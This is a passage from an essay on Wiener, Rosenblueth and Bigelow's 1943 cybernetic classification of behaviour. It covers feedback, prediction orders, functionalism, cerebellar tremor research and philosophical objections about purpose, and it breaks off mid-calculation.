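# Classifying behaviour and cognition by what a system does: Wiener's cybernetic scheme and its successors

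## Why classify behaviour without looking inside the system?

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, took shape in the United States during the 1940s. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), one of its founding documents, is a seven-page essay that sorts behaviour into kinds, from passive movement up to predicting the path of a moving target. Its scheme covers a torpedo, an amoeba and a cat. Arturo Rosenblueth was a Mexican physiologist at Harvard Medical School, Norbert Wiener a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Julian Bigelow an electrical engineer whom Wiener had hired for a war project. Later writers extended the scheme to learning, reflection and living tissue without a brain, but they still classified systems by what they do, regardless of what they are made of. The reasons for this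 approach came partly from an old dispute about purpose and partly from anti-aircraft gunnery.

### Purpose before 1943

If we say that a cat runs across a yard to catch a mouse, we explain its running by its goal. Philosophers call this kind of explanation teleological, from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. But the catch, if it happens, comes after the running, so if the catch caused the running, the cause would come later than its effect. Rosenblueth and colleagues give this as the chief reason teleology had been discredited. They thought that scientists, in rejecting this kind of cause, had also wrongly stopped recognising that purpose matters. The social scientist Lawrence Frank recalled in 1948 that scientists had also long rejected teleology as a supernatural or religious idea (cited in Nahas 2025, *Organisms as Agents*).

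John B. Watson, who wrote behaviourism's manifesto in 1913, wanted psychologists to study only what an outsider can observe, namely the stimuli that reach an animal and its responses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) lists two attractions of this approach: stimuli and responses are objectively observable, unlike thoughts and feelings, and behaviourists don't need to posit an inner agent who reads the mind's representations and whose own intelligence would then need explaining.

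Watson's strict behaviourism had little room for purpose, but Nahas describes a group he calls purposive behaviourists, among them the philosophers Ralph Barton Perry and Edwin Holt and the psychologist Edward Tolman. They thought purpose was visible in how a whole animal deals with its surroundings, and Tolman mocked the study of isolated responses as "muscle twitchism". Wiener attended Perry's and Holt's seminars as a student at Harvard and may have taken the idea from them, though Nahas calls the evidence limited and circumstantial. In 1942, however, Wiener wrote to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane that no behaviourist had ever really understood the possibilities of behaviour. By then, unlike the purposive behaviourists, he had spent a year or two working on the control of anti-aircraft guns.

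### The gun and the trembling hand

According to *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (Malapi-Nelson, 2015), an anti-aircraft shell of the period took up to 20 seconds to reach its height, by which time the aircraft might be two miles further on. The gunner therefore had to aim where the aircraft would be. The simplest way to predict this is to extend the aircraft's course in a straight line, but that fails once the pilot notices the first burst and begins to zigzag.

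In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) argued that even a zigzagging pilot was predictable. Too sharp a turn would make the pilot black out and might break up the aircraft. Moving the control surfaces changes only the acceleration, which takes time to change the velocity and then the position. A pilot under fire also tends to fall back on the manoeuvres he learned in training. A machine could therefore extract statistical information about the aircraft's future track from its past track.

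Bigelow, an active pilot who joined in January 1941, built a simulator to supply the data. A white spot of light moved around the four walls of a room, jumping at the corners as a pilot might dodge, while a test subject chased it with a red spot, using a joystick that responded with a delay. The mathematician George Stibitz inspected the resulting predictor and noted that its behaviour at a lead of one second was "positively uncanny". The predictor never became a useful weapon. Bell Laboratories had a simpler rival that did not use statistics, and Wiener and Bigelow accepted that it would have to go into service first. Pickering says in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project was not a success.

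The anti-aircraft predictor left its two designers with the habit of describing people and machines by how they respond to their inputs. One man flew the target and another pointed the gun, and Wiener needed to describe both in the same mathematics as the equipment. For that purpose, it made no difference that the gunner had muscles and the turret had motors.

Wiener and Bigelow also came to think that voluntary movement works as a ship's steering engine does. Someone picking up a pencil, Wiener points out, doesn't know which muscles he is using. He wills the result, and the remaining distance between hand and pencil regulates the movement at each moment. Engineers knew how such systems typically fail. If a correction is too abrupt, the rudder overshoots, the next correction overshoots further the other way, and the steering breaks into wild oscillation. Wiener and Bigelow therefore asked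 Rosenblueth, who had long worked with Walter Cannon, the physiologist of the body's self-regulation, whether there was a disorder in which a patient who reaches for something overshoots and swings uncontrollably to and fro. Rosenblueth answered at once that there was. Physicians called it purpose tremor, and it often went with injury to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. The patient sits quietly at rest, but when he tries to drink a glass of water, his hand swings so much that he empties the glass before it reaches his mouth. The opposite fault occurs in tabes dorsalis, a late form of syphilis in which the spinal cord no longer carries signals about where the legs are, and the patient totters if blindfolded.

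Wiener called the tremor "a most significant confirmation" of the feedback idea. That seems to me too strong for a resemblance between two patterns of movement. In the 1943 essay, he and his two co-authors only "venture to suggest" that the cerebellum controls the feedback in purposeful movement. Still, the episode shows that comparing behaviour from the outside can suggest a hypothesis about the mechanism inside.

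 A fault that engineers knew from ships gave a physiologist a specific idea about the brain, which he could then go and test.

### Input, output and feedback

Rosenblueth and colleagues define an object as anything that an observer separates from its surroundings to study. Its output is any change it produces in those surroundings, and its input is any outside event that modifies it. Its behaviour is any change with respect to its surroundings that can be detected from outside. This definition is broad enough to include the motion of a thrown stone, and they admit that it would be useless if behaviour could not be sorted into classes.

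A thermostat and its furnace can be treated as one object, with the room as its surroundings. Someone has set the dial to 20 degrees. A window blows open and the room cools to 17. This cooling is the input, and the heat from the furnace is the output. Control engineers call the dial setting the reference value, or set point, and the room's temperature the controlled variable. The three-degree gap between them turns the furnace on. The room warms until the gap closes, and the furnace goes off.

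Feedback, in the broad sense, means that some of an object's output returns to it as input, as the furnace's heat returns to the thermostat through the air in the room. The thermostat's feedback is negative because the returning signal works against the departure from 20 degrees. If the wiring were reversed so that warmth turned the furnace up, the feedback would be positive, and the furnace would burn more fuel as the room got hotter. Positive feedback also causes the howl when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker.

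Wiener gives the algebra of the simplest case. Let X be the command, A the factor by which a motor multiplies whatever reaches it, and λ the factor that scales the output before it returns. The motor receives the command minus the returning signal, so that

Y = X − λAY,

and its output is

AY = XA / (1 + λA).

If λ is 1 and A is 100, the output is about 0.99 of the command. If the motor loses half its strength and A drops to 50, the output is still about 0.98 of the command, whereas without feedback it would have fallen by half. This is why a steering engine with feedback holds its course under very different loads. Delay, however, can make the loop unstable. For a device that simply delays its input by a fixed time, Wiener shows that the loop is stable only while λ is below 1. Above that, each correction comes late and is too large, so the swings grow. A badly designed thermostat can make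 the temperature of a house swing in this way.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow used feedback to bring back the concept of purpose. They call active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, and teleological if negative feedback also controls it. A thermostat turns on the furnace because the room is currently at 17 degrees and the setting is 20, so the explanation doesn't require a future event to cause a present one.

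Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow write that purposefulness is "quite independent of causality" and that anyone studying purpose does well to avoid causal problems altogether. Nahas finds this needlessly radical. He thinks they most likely assigned causes to the study of a thing's inside and purposes to the study of its outward behaviour, so that talk of a goal causing earlier behaviour confuses the two kinds of study. If he is right, leaving out the inside was more than a convenience, because it let them dismiss the old objection that purpose requires backward causation.

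### Three ways to study a system

Rosenblueth and colleagues call their method "behavioristic" and contrast it with a "functional" one, meaning the study of an object's internal organisation, structure and properties. Modern readers will expect "functional" to mean nearly the opposite, so "structural" is a safer word for that kind of study.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also describes how organisms and machines differ in structure. Organisms consist mainly of colloids, with large and complicated protein molecules, and machines mainly of metals. Ions usually carry the electrical changes in an animal, while electrons carry the current in a machine. A human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working side by side, while a television receiver has the equivalent of one cone and scans the picture at about 20 million steps a second. These are differences in embodiment: a system's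 material, shape and bodily needs, as opposed to its pattern of input, output and control. The behaviouristic method deliberately leaves embodiment out so that the same description can fit a cat and a torpedo.

In the preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961), Wiener set out a procedure that shows how complete a description of behaviour can be without any knowledge of the system's inside. A black box is a device that performs a definite operation on its present and past input, and whose structure the observer need not know. A white box is one that the observer has built to a known plan. The observer feeds the same random electrical noise into a black box and a white box, multiplies the two outputs together, and averages the product over time. This average gives the weight that the white box should have in a model of the black one. Repeating the procedure with a whole set of suitable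 white boxes, and adding them up with their weights, produces a working equivalent of the black box, though its internal structure may be quite different.

Functionalism, in today's sense, is a third position. Functionalists hold that a state is a pain, a belief or a desire because of its causal role among inputs, outputs and other mental states, whatever material plays that role. A philosophical behaviourist, who makes a claim about what mental words mean and not just about method, equates pain with a disposition to wince, moan and so on. Someone who classifies by structure equates it with a kind of activity in the nervous system. In a deliberately simplified functionalist account from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, a wish to be rid of the state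 and, if no stronger wish interferes, wincing or moaning.

So functionalism, unlike behaviourism, does refer to a system's internal states. Hilary Putnam, who developed the view in a series of papers from 1960 onwards, took his model from computing. A machine table is a list of rules that give the machine's next state and output for each combination of current state and input. The same input can therefore lead to different outputs depending on the machine's current state, much as people who hear a forecast of rain take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. Putnam also allowed the rules to be probabilistic. The table specifies how the states are related, but not what they are made of.

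In his 1967 paper *The Nature of Mental States*, Putnam used this model against both rivals. If pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain, then mammals, reptiles and octopuses must all be in that same state whenever they are in pain, and no creature incapable of pain could be in it. Putnam granted that this was possible, since evolution produced very similar eyes in octopuses and mammals from different kinds of cells. But the theory requires a shared physical state for every psychological state, so a single exception, such as hunger, would refute it. Putnam thought such an exception overwhelmingly probable. His argument relies on what philosophers call multiple realisation, the possibility that different materials or structures carry out the same function.

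Hilary Putnam argues against behaviourism by imagining two animals whose motor nerves have all been cut. Neither can do anything, so their actual and potential behaviour is the same. But if one animal's pain fibres have also been cut, only the other feels pain.

Putnam concedes that his own proposal is incomplete. Everything is a machine of his kind under some description, so the theory has content only once someone specifies which sort of machine table a creature needs to feel pain. He offers a few hints (something like preferences, an ability to learn from experience, sensors for damage) and leaves the rest to psychology.

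Putnam says that if two systems behave alike, that is some reason to suspect that their functional organisation is alike, but a much weaker reason to suspect that they are alike in physical detail. Ignoring a system's material is therefore different from ignoring its organisation. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow ignored both, at least in their official method, while Putnam ignored only the material. Most later attempts to rank systems by how much they can foresee, learn or pursue fall somewhere between these two positions, and all of them raise the question of what an observer can learn about a system's degree of cognition while ignoring its material.

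## How does the 1943 scheme sort behaviour, step by step?

Rosenblueth and colleagues sort behaviour with four yes-or-no questions, and only a "yes" leads to the next. Does the object supply the energy for what it does? Is the behaviour directed to a goal? Do signals from the goal correct the behaviour along the way? Does the behaviour aim at where the goal will be, and not just where it is? Behaviour that passes all four is then ranked by its order of prediction.

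### Energy and purpose

Behaviour is active if the object itself is the source of the energy in its output. The object may have taken in that energy earlier, as a cat does from food, so long as the present input doesn't drive the output directly. Behaviour is passive if all the energy in the output comes from the immediate input, as with a thrown stone, or if the object controls energy that stays outside it, as a soaring bird does with the wind. Even if the bird is looking for prey and constantly adjusting its wings, its soaring is passive because the moving air keeps it up, so the scheme doesn't classify it as purposeful or purposeless. When the same bird flaps its wings, its behaviour is active, since the division applies to each reaction separately and not to the animal as a whole.

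Whether behaviour counts as active also depends on where the observer draws the object's boundary. A thermostat and its furnace together burn fuel to heat a room, so their behaviour is active. The thermostat alone only switches energy that stays outside it, so its behaviour is passive, like that of a bird soaring on the wind. Rosenblueth and colleagues don't discuss such cases, and their definition of an object leaves the choice of boundary to the observer.

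Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event, as when a torpedo meets a ship or a hand closes on a glass. All other active behaviour is purposeless. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow concede that "may be interpreted" is vague, and later critics disputed whether it puts the purpose in the system or in the observer's description. They defend the idea of purpose with voluntary actions, such as picking up a pencil, in which a person chooses the result and not which muscles to use. They think this also explains why physiologists had learned so little about voluntary movement by stimulating the motor area of the brain. In their view, the electrode activates an output pathway but not a purpose. They therefore call the purpose of a voluntary act "a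 physiological fact", which is surprising because their method leaves physiology out.

Rosenblueth and colleagues also reject the view that all machines are purposeful. They count a machine as purposeful only if its own performance shows a goal, whatever its maker or user wants from it. Designers make a roulette wheel precisely so that it has no goal. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands don't move towards any particular final condition. Someone can use a gun for a definite purpose, but can also fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because pursuing a target is part of how it works. Engineers had coined the word "servomechanism" for machines of this kind.

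The roulette wheel and the clock fit these definitions badly. The croupier's hand supplies the energy for each spin, so on a strict reading the wheel is as passive as a thrown stone, unless its turning counts as stored energy. The clock keeps a definite correlation in time with an outside event, the rotation of the earth, and falls outside the purposeful class only because the correlation must be a "final condition". But a thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees all winter never reaches a final moment either, so it counts as purposeful only if "final condition" can mean a state that the system keeps returning to. The goals in the 1943 essay are mostly things to reach or hit.

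### Correction along the way

In the essay's strict sense, purposeful behaviour has feedback if signals from the goal modify it while it is in progress. A snake striking at a frog, or a frog striking at a fly, gets no such signals because the strike leaves hardly any time for nerve impulses to travel from the retina through the nervous system to the muscles. A target-seeking torpedo can keep correcting its course until it hits. Continuous correction is more effective, especially when the goal moves, but it can also fail in a way that a single strike cannot.

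Suppose a machine steers towards a light and is pointing 10 degrees to one side of it. At each step, it measures the error and turns back by k times that amount. The new error is the old one multiplied by (1 − k).

| Step | k = 0.5 | k = 1.5 | k = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | −5 | −15 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | −1.25 | −33.75 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 50.625 |

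A minus sign means that the machine points to the other side of the light. With k at 0.5, it turns smoothly towards the light. With k at 1.5, it overshoots every time but still settles, because each error is half the size of the one before. At exactly 2, it would swing between 10 and −10 for ever. With k at 2.5, every correction is in the right direction but too big, so the swings grow until the machine loses the light.

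Real systems also take time to measure and respond. If the machine acts on an error reading that is one step old, the new error is the current one minus k times the previous one. Starting from a steady error of 10, a k of 1.5 now gives −5, −20, −12.5, 17.5 and 36.25, so a setting that was stable without the delay has become unstable. After the first step the machine has overshot to −5, but it is still acting on the old reading of 10 and pushes further the wrong way. A k of 0.5 gives 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.25 and 0, and the swings die out. In this simple loop, a delay of one step lowers the limit on k from 2 to 1. When a correction arrives half a cycle late, it pushes the machine in the direction it is already swinging. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe the same problem when they write that badly damped feedback turns from negative to positive at certain frequencies of oscillation.

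### Prediction and its orders

An amoeba follows the source it moves towards, and Rosenblueth and colleagues see no evidence that it extrapolates the path of a moving source. A cat chasing a running mouse, by contrast, heads for a place the mouse hasn't reached yet.

Suppose that the mouse is 12 m away and runs at 3 m/s, at right angles to the line from the cat, and that the cat runs at 5 m/s. If they meet after t seconds, the mouse has run 3t metres and the cat 5t. The cat's path is the longest side of a right-angled triangle, so

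(5t)² = 12² + (3t)².

This gives 16t² = 144, so t is 3 s. The cat runs 15 m in a straight line and catches the mouse 9 m along the mouse's path.

A cat that always runs towards the mouse's present position sets off straight across, then curves round until it is chasing from behind. Let r be the distance between the animals, x the mouse's lead along its own direction of travel, and c the cosine of the angle between their directions. The cat runs at 5 m/s and the mouse at 3 m/s, so r changes at a rate of 3c − 5 and x at a rate of 3 − 5c. The terms in c cancel in the sum 5r + 3x, so it falls by 16 every second. The sum starts at 60, since r is 12 and x is 0, and reaches 0 when the cat catches the mouse. The chase therefore takes 60/16 = 3.75 s, and the cat runs 18.75 m.

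Prediction saves three quarters of a second. If the mouse has a hole 10 m along its path, the cat that predicts will catch it and the other won't. In an open yard both cats catch the mouse, and only the shape of the cat's path distinguishes them. A straight path doesn't prove that the cat is predicting, because a cat could run the same line by keeping the mouse at a constant bearing, without working out a meeting point.

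The tree puts prediction under feedback, which makes sense for the cat because if the mouse swerves after one second, the cat has to correct its course towards a new meeting point. Wiener later called this anticipatory feedback. His example was duck shooting, where the shooter tries to reduce the error between the gun's position and the duck's expected position.

Prediction needs information about time and at least one dimension of space. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore class a bloodhound on a trail as non-predictive, because they think smell indicates only distance. Hearing and, better still, sight locate things more accurately and so allow more effective prediction. To predict the path of a moving light, a machine needs a photoelectric cell, but it also needs a structure that can interpret what the cell detects. Here they explain a limit on behaviour in terms of internal organisation,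 which the behaviouristic method officially leaves out.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow then rank predictive behaviour by order. A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction because it foresees only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order because the thrower must foresee the paths of both target and stone. Shooting with a sling or a bow requires predictions of a still higher order. They think it likely that the nervous system of a rat or a dog doesn't permit third- or fourth-order predictions, and they suggest that this may be part of what separates humans from other mammals.

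"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" gives these examples but doesn't define "order". If the order is the number of paths to be foreseen, it is hard to say what the archer foresees beyond the paths of the target and the arrow. The cat is also a problem, because the calculation above needed its speed as well as the mouse's to find the meeting point. If the stone's path counts for the thrower, it isn't obvious why the cat's own path shouldn't count for the cat, which would make its chase second-order. An engineer might instead use "order" to distinguish a predictor that allows only for a steady speed from one that also allows for a changing speed. Until someone defines the term, no experiment can show that a dog is incapable of third-order prediction.

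### The tree and its missing branch

The table sets out the divisions from left to right. A dash means that the observer never reaches the question.

| Behaviour | Does the object supply the energy? | Is there a final condition? | Do signals from the goal correct it on the way? | Does it extrapolate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrown object, soaring bird | No | – | – | – |
| Roulette, clock | Yes | No | – | – |
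| Striking snake | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| Amoeba following a source | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Target-seeking torpedo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on its guidance |
| Cat chasing a mouse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, first order |
| Person throwing a stone at a moving target | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, second order |
| Archer shooting at a moving target | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, higher order |

Rosenblueth and colleagues don't say whether their torpedo predicts, only that both predictive and non-predictive servomechanisms exist.

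The archer's place is doubtful for a different reason. Once the arrow has left the string, no signal from the target can change its course, so by the feedback test the shot belongs with the snake's strike. If we counted the aiming as part of the behaviour, because the archer watches the target and adjusts the bow, we would also have to count the snake's watching the frog before it strikes.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but its next few lines describe purposeful behaviour without feedback. It supports the general claim with a weaker one, that some signals from the goal must direct the behaviour at some time. A snake's glimpse of a frog before it strikes would meet that requirement. If such a glimpse counts as feedback, the snake's strike involves feedback, and the class of purposeful behaviour without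 feedback is nearly empty. It would still include the paper's example of a machine that someone sets to hit a luminous object although the machine can't detect light, because that machine gets no signal from the goal at all. The classification makes better sense if "without feedback" means without correction during the act, and if we drop the claim about all purposeful behaviour.

The scheme has no class for prediction without feedback, because it divides only feedback behaviour into predictive and non-predictive. Yet prediction is most useful when there is no time for correction. A frog shooting its tongue at a moving fly, for example, has to aim at where the fly is about to be, and it gets no feedback on the way. Engineers now use "feedforward" for control that works out a command in advance instead of waiting for an error. This kind of control matters for the essay's one physiological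 hypothesis.

### The overshooting machine and the cerebellum

Rosenblueth and colleagues compare the growing swings of purpose tremor with those of a light-guided machine that overshoots, as with k at 2.5, until it misses its moving target. They suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. Physicians already linked the tremor with cerebellar damage, and the comparison added an idea of what goes wrong there.

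The tremor part of the idea has lasted well. Manto and Mitoma's (2025) review *Cerebellar syndromes* explains the tremor in much the same way: the patient's finger passes the target before the correction comes, and a series of late corrections overshoots in both directions. *Is MS Intention Tremor Amplitude Related to Changed Peripheral Reflexes?* cites work in which mechanical loads on the limb changed both the size and the frequency of cerebellar tremor, which also suggests that feedback is involved.

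Manto and Mitoma describe experiments on rapid elbow bending that gave an important clue to why the corrections are late. The biceps starts the movement and the triceps brakes it. In healthy people, the triceps becomes active before the bending has stretched it, so the braking anticipates the movement and can't be a reflex response to the stretch. In patients with cerebellar damage, the triceps brakes too late and the arm goes too far. Manto and Mitoma report a consensus that the fault lies in an internal model, a structure inside a system that stands for something outside it and can predict it. This one predicts the result of a movement from the present state of the limb and the commands on their way to the muscles. Neuroscientists call it a forward model.

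If that is right, the damage might leave the patient's ability to correct errors intact and remove only the predictions that would make many corrections unnecessary. Zimmet, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control*, tested this with eleven patients and eleven healthy people of similar age. Each person's arm lay in a robotic frame that allowed only the elbow to move. A screen hid the arm, and a dot showed where the fingertip was. Participants tried to keep the dot on a target whose motion combined 15 sine waves, which made it very hard to anticipate. On some trials, without telling the participants, the experimenters made the dot move 35 per cent more or 35 per cent less than the hand. Someone using the dot to correct his movements should make smaller movements in the first case and larger ones in the second. Both groups did so to a similar extent, and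 neither compensated fully.

The groups differed more clearly when the target followed a single sine wave. The healthy people tracked it with little or no lag, while the patients fell further behind as the wave got faster. Ten of the eleven healthy people tracked better than the patient matched to them by age.

Zimmet and colleagues then fitted a range of control models to the data from the unpredictable target. In the four models they preferred, patients responded to their own hand movement after about 140 to 180 milliseconds, roughly the time visual feedback takes, while healthy people responded with no delay. Nerve signals take time to travel, so the researchers infer that the healthy brain predicts where the hand is now. The delay matters in practice because a hand moving at one metre a second travels 15 cm in 150 milliseconds.

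Their account resembles a device engineers call a Smith predictor. The controller simulates the limb to estimate its present position and stores the estimate until the delayed sensory feedback arrives. It then corrects only for the difference between the two. In 1948 Wiener had suggested a related idea, adding a predictor to a feedback loop whose moving part responds slowly, but his predictor would anticipate the incoming signal rather than the limb's position.

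The patients' feedback isn't entirely normal. Zimmet and colleagues cite an earlier study in which patients reacted more weakly and slightly later when a machine pushed the elbow and they had to rely more on their sense of limb position than on sight. The cursor test found no significant difference between the groups, but with only eleven people in each, that is not strong evidence that the groups are the same. Zimmet and colleagues also acknowledge that other kinds of predictor could explain their data.

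A preprint from the same laboratory, *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia* (Cao, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), complicates matters further. It tested 17 people with ataxia, the loss of coordination that cerebellar damage causes, and 18 people without it, using virtual-reality equipment sent to their homes. Participants followed a target that moved unpredictably while the dot that showed their hand jittered in an unrelated, equally unpredictable pattern. Because the patterns were unrelated, Cao and colleagues could separate responses to the target itself, which they call feedforward, from corrections of the visible error. The feedforward responses of people with ataxia had the same form as those of people without it but came later, at 245 milliseconds against 185. Their corrections were also later, at 144 milliseconds against 123. Cao and colleagues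 had expected the form of the feedforward responses to differ, as it should if the brain's model for turning a desired movement into commands had become inaccurate.

The corrections of people with ataxia were also about a quarter weaker. When Cao and colleagues raised the corrections to healthy strength in a simulation, tracking became slightly worse. The delayed loop in the worked example shows why this could happen. The longer the delay, the smaller the corrections must be to keep the swings from growing. The weaker corrections may therefore be a way of coping with the delay rather than a second fault. In this task, at least, the main problem seems to be the timing of the corrections, not their size. This bears on a suggestion in Wiener's *Cybernetics* that the cerebellum keeps the muscular response in proportion to sensory input. However, Cao and colleagues tested a model that works from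 the desired movement back to the command, not the forward model that predicts a command's result, so their findings don't refute the consensus that Manto and Mitoma report.

If an experimenter alters the sound of a speaker's voice in his headphones, the speaker shifts his pronunciation to compensate. Several studies have found that people with cerebellar degeneration compensate more than healthy people do, though others have not. In the preprint *Modeling framework disentangles cerebellar mechanisms in speech feedback control*, Pongos, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran more than a million simulations of a speech-control model to compare five proposed functions of the cerebellum. A less certain forward model, which leads the speaker to rely more on what he hears, best explained the difference between the groups. When they gave the forward model in the simulated patients the healthy level of certainty,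 the simulation's error rose about fivefold. A change in the forward model's certainty could also partly make up for a change in the timing of movements, so different combinations of faults could produce the same corrections.

The 1943 hypothesis was mostly right about the loop but too simple about the cerebellum. Most of these studies suggest that the cerebellum matters more for the prediction and timing that keep corrections small and prompt than for making the corrections. It may share even that role, since *Corticocerebellar Effective Connectivity During Adapting to vs. Ignoring Delayed Visual Movement Feedback* attributes forward models to the cerebellum together with the posterior parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain. Calling control of movement the cerebellum's "main function" also now looks too narrow. Damage to some parts of it also impairs planning, spatial reasoning,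 language and the control of emotion, and Manto and Mitoma trace these problems to failed prediction as well.

The abstraction therefore produced a hypothesis precise enough for later researchers to test and correct. Zimmet and colleagues still used a largely black-box method. They controlled what people saw, measured how the elbow moved, and fitted models to the relation between the two, without recording anything from the brain. But an oscillation alone can come from corrections that are too strong, a longer delay, or the loss of a prediction that used to compensate for the delay. The experimenters needed carefully designed inputs to tell these causes apart. They also needed structural information, namely which people had a damaged cerebellum, to connect any of these causes with the cerebellum.

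### Acts and the systems that perform them

Rosenblueth and colleagues list several weaknesses of their own tree. They write that each division picks out one feature arbitrarily and leaves "an amorphous remainder". The class of purposeless behaviour, for example, includes both the roulette wheel, which is meant to be unpredictable, and the clock, which is meant to be regular. They label the class "random", which suits only the roulette wheel.

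They also admit that the criteria are heterogeneous. The divisions concern, in turn, a source of energy, an observer's interpretation, the route of a signal and the use of extrapolation, so no single quantity increases from one division to the next. Someone could equally well begin by asking whether behaviour is continuous, or whether output is proportional to input. That would separate an ordinary thermostat, which is either on or off, from the steering machine of the worked example, which turns further the larger its error. The 1943 tree places both on the same branch.

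Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow chose these divisions partly because the class of predictive behaviour suggests a series of increasingly complex tests for animals. That would be a good use of the class, but the tests would need a definition of the order of a prediction, which the essay lacks.

The tree doesn't record learning. A cat that catches its hundredth mouse far more efficiently than its first still makes a first-order prediction. Learning can also move an act from one branch to another. *Purkinje Cells in Crus I and II Encode the Visual Stimulus*, a study of monkeys learning a task, summarises the usual view that as the cerebellum's forward model develops, errors gradually refine its predictions and control shifts from feedback to feedforward. On the 1943 tree, a movement that no longer needs correction on the way moves to the snake's class, which is on a branch with fewer divisions,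 even though the performance is more skilled.

For the same reason, the tree is a poor guide to how advanced a system is, though later writers redrew it as a ladder. It sorts acts, and one person can perform acts from every branch in a day. If she slips on ice and slides, her behaviour is passive. If she slaps at a mosquito too fast to adjust her hand, her behaviour is purposeful but without feedback. If she follows a smell of gas to the cooker, she corrects her course without predicting anything, whereas archery requires prediction. None of these acts shows the limit of what she can do. An observer who saw only the search for the gas leak would correctly put that behaviour in the same class as the amoeba's movement.

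## Is purpose in the system or in the observer's description?

The words "may be interpreted" in the 1943 definition of purposeful behaviour suggest that the observer supplies the purpose. Yet Rosenblueth and colleagues also treat the purpose of a voluntary act as a physiological fact and call a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", which suggests that the purpose is in the system. They call their own definition "operationally largely meaningless" but keep the concept because they find it useful.

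"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" argues that feedback makes the concept of teleology more precise. But it defines the error that controls teleological behaviour as the distance from "the final state interpreted as the purpose", so someone still has to decide which state to measure the error from.

### Taylor's objections and the pursuing car

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, examined these definitions in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, published in October 1950 in *Philosophy of Science*, the same journal as the original essay. Taylor (1950) pointed out that a still object would count as behaving if the things around it moved, since the essay defined behaviour as any change with respect to the surroundings. He also noted that the 1943 essay never defines "correlation", although it requires a purposeful object to reach a definite correlation with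 something else. He took the word in its ordinary sense, to mean that two things stand in some mutual relationship.

On that reading, the definition excludes very little. When a clock's spring runs down, its hands stop at a definite angle to each other and to the door of the room. The clock has supplied the energy and reached a final condition. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow deny that its movement "strives" towards such a condition, but striving is what the definition was meant to explain.

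Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo makes a noise, burns fuel and sinks a ship. Perhaps we call only the sinking its goal because navies use torpedoes to sink ships.

Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied in the same issue with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They imagine a car following a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, opens with this passage.

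Their example suggests an answer to the question about the torpedo. If the man crosses the road, the car crosses too, and if he doubles back, it turns round. The car's noise and fuel consumption also result from its behaviour, but it doesn't steer to produce them. An observer can therefore identify the goal by finding which result the behaviour adjusts to, without asking what anyone wanted. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, cites another case from the reply, a weapon that turns out to be organised to kill innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions. If a machine's goal were only its maker's purpose, the two couldn't differ in this way.

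In a rejoinder, Taylor granted that the reply had removed some of his difficulties. He also accepted the criticism that he had offered no account of purpose himself, and supplied one. Roughly, someone acts with a purpose if he acts because he desires a result and believes the act will help bring it about. Taylor used "belief" broadly, so that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. He added that the cybernetic view was not new, since the purposive behaviourist Ralph Barton Perry had discussed a virtually identical thesis in 1917, using the same examples of the thermostat and the steam-engine governor.

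Taylor's account can distinguish a driver's purpose from the target that the car's movements suggest, which the example of the pursuing car leaves out. Suppose the driver wants to kill Smith but has mistaken Jones for him. The car swerves whenever Jones does, so its movements all suggest that Jones is the target, although the driver's purpose concerns Smith. But the account applies to a torpedo only if a torpedo has beliefs and desires, so Taylor loses the common classification of machines and animals that the 1943 essay was written to provide. He also explains purpose by desire, a closely related idea. Tugby gives a similar reason why philosophers who want to analyse goals in purely mechanical terms don't appeal to a designer's intentions.

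### The empty mousehole

Israel Scheffler, a philosopher at Harvard, raised two more difficulties in a 1959 article and in his book *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963). The 1943 definitions refer to an object that the system reaches and to signals that come from the goal. But people search for things that don't exist, and a cat may crouch in front of a mousehole when there are no mice in the house. The cat seems to be waiting for a mouse, but there is none to reach or to send signals.

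The other difficulty is that the same behaviour can fit several goals. If nothing comes out of the hole, the cat's crouching is as consistent with waiting for a bird as with waiting for a mouse, because the cat never makes a catch that would show which it was waiting for.

Even when a system succeeds, an observer can't always tell what its goal is. A thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees also holds its own sensor at 20 degrees and keeps the mercury in a wall thermometer at a certain height. As long as the three vary together, the observer has no reason to call one of them the goal and the others side effects.

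Failure, on the other hand, can be quite informative. Take the light-guided machine whose corrections are two and a half times too large. An observer who can't see the light records its compass headings as 50, 25 and 62.5 degrees. If the machine always corrects by a fixed multiple of its error, each heading's distance from the hidden target is a constant r times the previous one. The successive changes in heading are in the same ratio, so

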